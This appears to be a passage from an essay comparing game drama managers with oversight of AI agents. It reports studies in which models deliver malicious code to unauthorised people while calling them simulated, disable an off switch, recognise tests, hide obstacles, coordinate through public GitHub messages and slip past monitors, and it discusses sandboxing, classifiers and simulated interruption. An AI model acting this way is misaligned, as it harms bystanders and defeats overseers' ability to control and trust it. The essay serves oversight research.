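Even the right transcript can mislead an overseer. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study of the July incident for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often described the people it was targeting as simulated characters in the exercise. An overseer who accepted that description would have seen nothing wrong. According to the study, Anthropic's automated monitor would probably have missed one of Anthropic's own incidents for this reason.

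Drama managers also work from incomplete descriptions, but in a game, a fact that nobody has represented can't change what happens. The maintainer was a real person whether or not the agent or its overseers had recorded that fact.

### Staged worlds

A drama manager can rewrite anything the player hasn't observed, while an overseer can do so only in a simulation. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, proposed using a simulation to interrupt agents safely. They considered a robot that keeps learning from rewards while it works. Each time an operator presses the off switch, the robot loses reward. If it blocks the switch while trying random actions, it earns more and learns to do so again.

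In their scheme, pressing the switch disconnects the agent from its real sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual copy of its surroundings. The agent continues its task there and keeps collecting rewards while the operator moves the real robot to safety.

Riedl and Harrison tried this in a small grid where the agent earned 10 points for each turn on one square and lost a point for each turn elsewhere. A simulated person walked around the grid and sometimes pressed the switch, which sent the agent away from the scoring square. The agent could also go to the switch and disable it. Each trial lasted 1,000 turns.

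| Condition | Reward the agent recorded | Did it disable the switch? |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Interruptions during training, with the virtual world | 9,967 | No |

With the virtual world, the agent recorded the highest possible score even though the robot spent 263 turns away from its square, so about a quarter of the reward was for work that nobody did.

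Returning the agent to reality was the difficult part, because the robot was no longer where the agent's inputs showed it to be. Riedl and Harrison kept the agent in the virtual world while a frozen copy of it steered the robot back. When they left out this step, the agent lost reward on the way back. It still ignored the switch in the original grid, but after they moved the switch and removed the penalty for being elsewhere, it disabled the switch every time.

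They tested the method only in grid worlds, which are easy to copy perfectly, and said it offered no guarantee if an agent could inspect and change its own code. The method also depends on the agent never detecting the substitution, and overseers can't count on that with recent language models.

In later tests, AISI simulated the agent's whole environment from the start. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes pre-release tests of an OpenAI model using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate everything the agent encounters. Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models on 100 scenarios of this kind. Each scenario gave the agent an authorised target, and the researchers recorded how often it tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. They also read the models' reasoning to see why the other runs had stopped short of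 this.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical difficulties |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
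| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical difficulties |

The two scores of zero mean different things. GPT-5.5 sometimes developed an attack and usually stopped because it hit an obstacle, so it might go further where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 usually gave a better reason. But the newer Claude models also wrote much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they act as intended), so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

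Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs, although it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked afterwards. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced a successor. Help Net Security reported that the successor voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

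GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. One would dismiss a murder in a game, but Järviniemi and colleagues advise against dismissing Astra's attacks in the same way, because models also make this claim when it is false, as Mythos 5 did in July. When a model suspects a test, an attack is therefore still a warning, but good behaviour is weak evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

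### Predicting an agent

Drama managers predict characters much better than they predict players. A manager can run a character's program in advance to see what it will choose, but the *Anchorhead* manager's predictions of what players would enjoy were generally weak. For an overseer, predicting what an agent will do is more like predicting a player than a character.

Thespian's director, for example, could calculate how having a gun would change Red's choice. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to change Mythos 5's choice with new information, but failed. During long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of an agent's work with a summary to keep it within the amount of text the model can handle. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.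 They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation, or asked it about the situation directly.

The added information changed Mythos 5's answers without changing its behaviour. With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but with all 16 it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. Researchers counted preparing an attack as going on with it, so not all of these runs ended in a completed attack.

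Asking an agent what it thinks of an action is a poor way to predict whether it will take that action. Six of the seven models tested often continued in situations where they said, when asked, that continuing would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

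Mythos 5 often used bad arguments to defend its view that the maintainer was simulated. It commonly cited the project's file of instructions for Claude, as if only an AI agent would keep one, although many human programmers do. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported this view, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they call their evidence indirect because they don't know how Anthropic trained it.

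A more capable agent might also predict its overseers better than they predict it. A small precedent is the players of *Little Red Riding Hood*, who learned to keep disrupting the plot until the drama manager gave up. Recognising a test is a limited form of the same skill, since it involves working out what the people who set the task want to know. None of these studies shows an agent anticipating its overseers' decisions in detail, but they do show overseers failing to anticipate an agent, whose behaviour was more extensive and severe than AISI had expected.

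### When the people affected aren't playing

IN-TALE's repeated bomb plots frustrated some users, but the bombs were fictional. Mythos 5 was similarly persistent in July, and the people it tried to deceive had never agreed to take part in anything.

UK AISI attributes the behaviour partly to that persistence and partly to its own choices. The exercise was difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it look as if no permitted solution existed. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid real people, because it hadn't thought that instruction necessary. The faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

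The test conditions were unusual, and AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also says that the margin between success and failure was sometimes narrow, and that people's vigilance, rather than a technical barrier, determined the outcome. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment.

A drama manager can allow a risky scene and repair the plot afterwards, but an overseer can't recall a message that a stranger has already read. UK AISI's later post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), therefore concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

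### Pausing, refusing and reporting obstacles

Despite these differences, several habits from drama management apply to agents too, including Nelson and Mateas's preference for interventions that a manager can undo. Overseers forecast less reliably than drama managers, so they have more reason to use reversible measures like pausing an agent or withholding a permission while they investigate. The same reasoning favours giving the agent work that others can undo, such as edits to a copy of a file. A permanent block still makes sense for things the agent doesn't need, such as internet access for an entirely offline task.

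Refusals should also be recognisable as refusals. Mimesis disguised its refusals as accidents, which could backfire with an agent. Mythos 5 mostly stopped because of practical difficulties, and an agent that mistakes a refusal for a technical fault has good reason to try another route.

The experiment with the edited summaries offers some support for giving explicit instructions. Sixteen pieces of evidence didn't stop Mythos 5 in any of 25 runs. When Järviniemi and colleagues added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25. They are right to stress those three failures, because an overseer can't rely on an instruction that an agent sometimes ignores. But the drop from 25 to 3 suggests that an explicit prohibition can work where facts that only imply one do not. This was a single scenario, and the researchers put the prohibition in the summary, where an overseer's instructions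 wouldn't normally appear.

An agent also needs an acceptable way to say that it can't do what someone asked. Thespian in effect does this when an author's examples conflict, but agents sometimes hide the problem. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported in November 2026 that in two tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra had. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this in a section on "blocker deception".

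OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. But the experiments on the spread of reward hacking showed that permission to stop isn't always enough. Overseers can also reduce the temptation by checking that a task is possible, and AISI now plans to confirm that agents can solve its exercises by the intended route.

### Coordinating a thousand agents

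Drama managers coordinate a handful of characters, but teams of AI agents can be much larger. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes how Anthropic ran 1,000 agents at once on an early version of the model to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Anthropic had already published such a proof, which had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days. The new team finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher directing it.

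Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove, including the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 results from the earlier project. One agent led 999 helpers. The lead had to divide and assign the work, and the helpers had to ask the lead if a task was unclear. They claimed tasks, shared notes and recorded finished work in a common database. Each agent wrote its proofs in a separate copy of the project, and a grader checked what the agents submitted to the shared version.

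This resembles the Interactive Drama Architecture, except that here the director was another agent and had no plot to follow. During the run, the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left, each encouraging it to continue.

Encouraging an agent to keep going could be risky if it persists too much, but Anthropic had limited what a persistent agent could do. Every agent worked in an isolated environment without internet access. A separate program called a classifier checked each command and file edit for prohibited behaviour before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards.

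The shared record seems to have mattered as much as the hierarchy. The first attempts in the earlier project failed because agents lost track of the state of the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) adds that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with clear inputs and outputs, and do worse as long-lived equals with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

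Anthropic calls the proof a toy experiment, and the task suited a large team unusually well because the agents could divide it into parts and Lean could check each one. No drama manager has had such a reliable evaluation function, and most office work doesn't have one either. Martin doesn't compare the hierarchy with another way of organising the same team, so the result shows that it can work but not that it is the best option.

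Agents may also set up channels that nobody intended. During the July incident, one agent left public messages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offering to work with others on the same exercise. Later agents found its instructions and reused accounts it left behind. Anthropic's team had a database that its overseers could read.

### Hidden and open steering

The Oz group wanted to guide players without making them feel manipulated, and later designers often hid their drama managers' guidance for the same reason. Hiding it is usually defensible in a game because the player has chosen to enter a fiction, the guidance is there for her enjoyment, and she can stop at any time. Even so, players sometimes object, as one did to *Anchorhead*'s deniers.

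Someone who asks an AI system for help hasn't agreed to hidden intervention. She may rely on the answer for a decision about her work or health, and she needs to know if something has restricted it. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes a safeguard that intervenes openly. When it detects possible misuse in a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the system tells the user. A drama manager would normally make such a substitution without mentioning it. Telling the user matters because the safeguard sometimes catches harmless requests, and a user who didn't know about the switch might take the older model's answer for the best that Fable 5 could give.

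It is harder to say whether deceiving an AI agent wrongs it, but the case for openness doesn't depend on the answer. Hidden steering works only until the agent notices it, and an agent that has learned to expect simulations may also disbelieve a true warning. Järviniemi and colleagues didn't test whether experience of simulations made Mythos 5 dismiss the evidence about the maintainer, but the model's readiness to call a real person simulated is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

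Tests are a partial exception, because an agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently. Overseers can reasonably conceal that a particular scenario is staged if the agent's actions in it can't affect anyone, and they can still be open about running such tests. Misleading an agent about its surroundings while it does real work is harder to justify.

Anthropic's four incidents show that a false description of an agent's environment can be dangerous even when nobody intends to deceive. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a configuration error, the systems it broke into were real.
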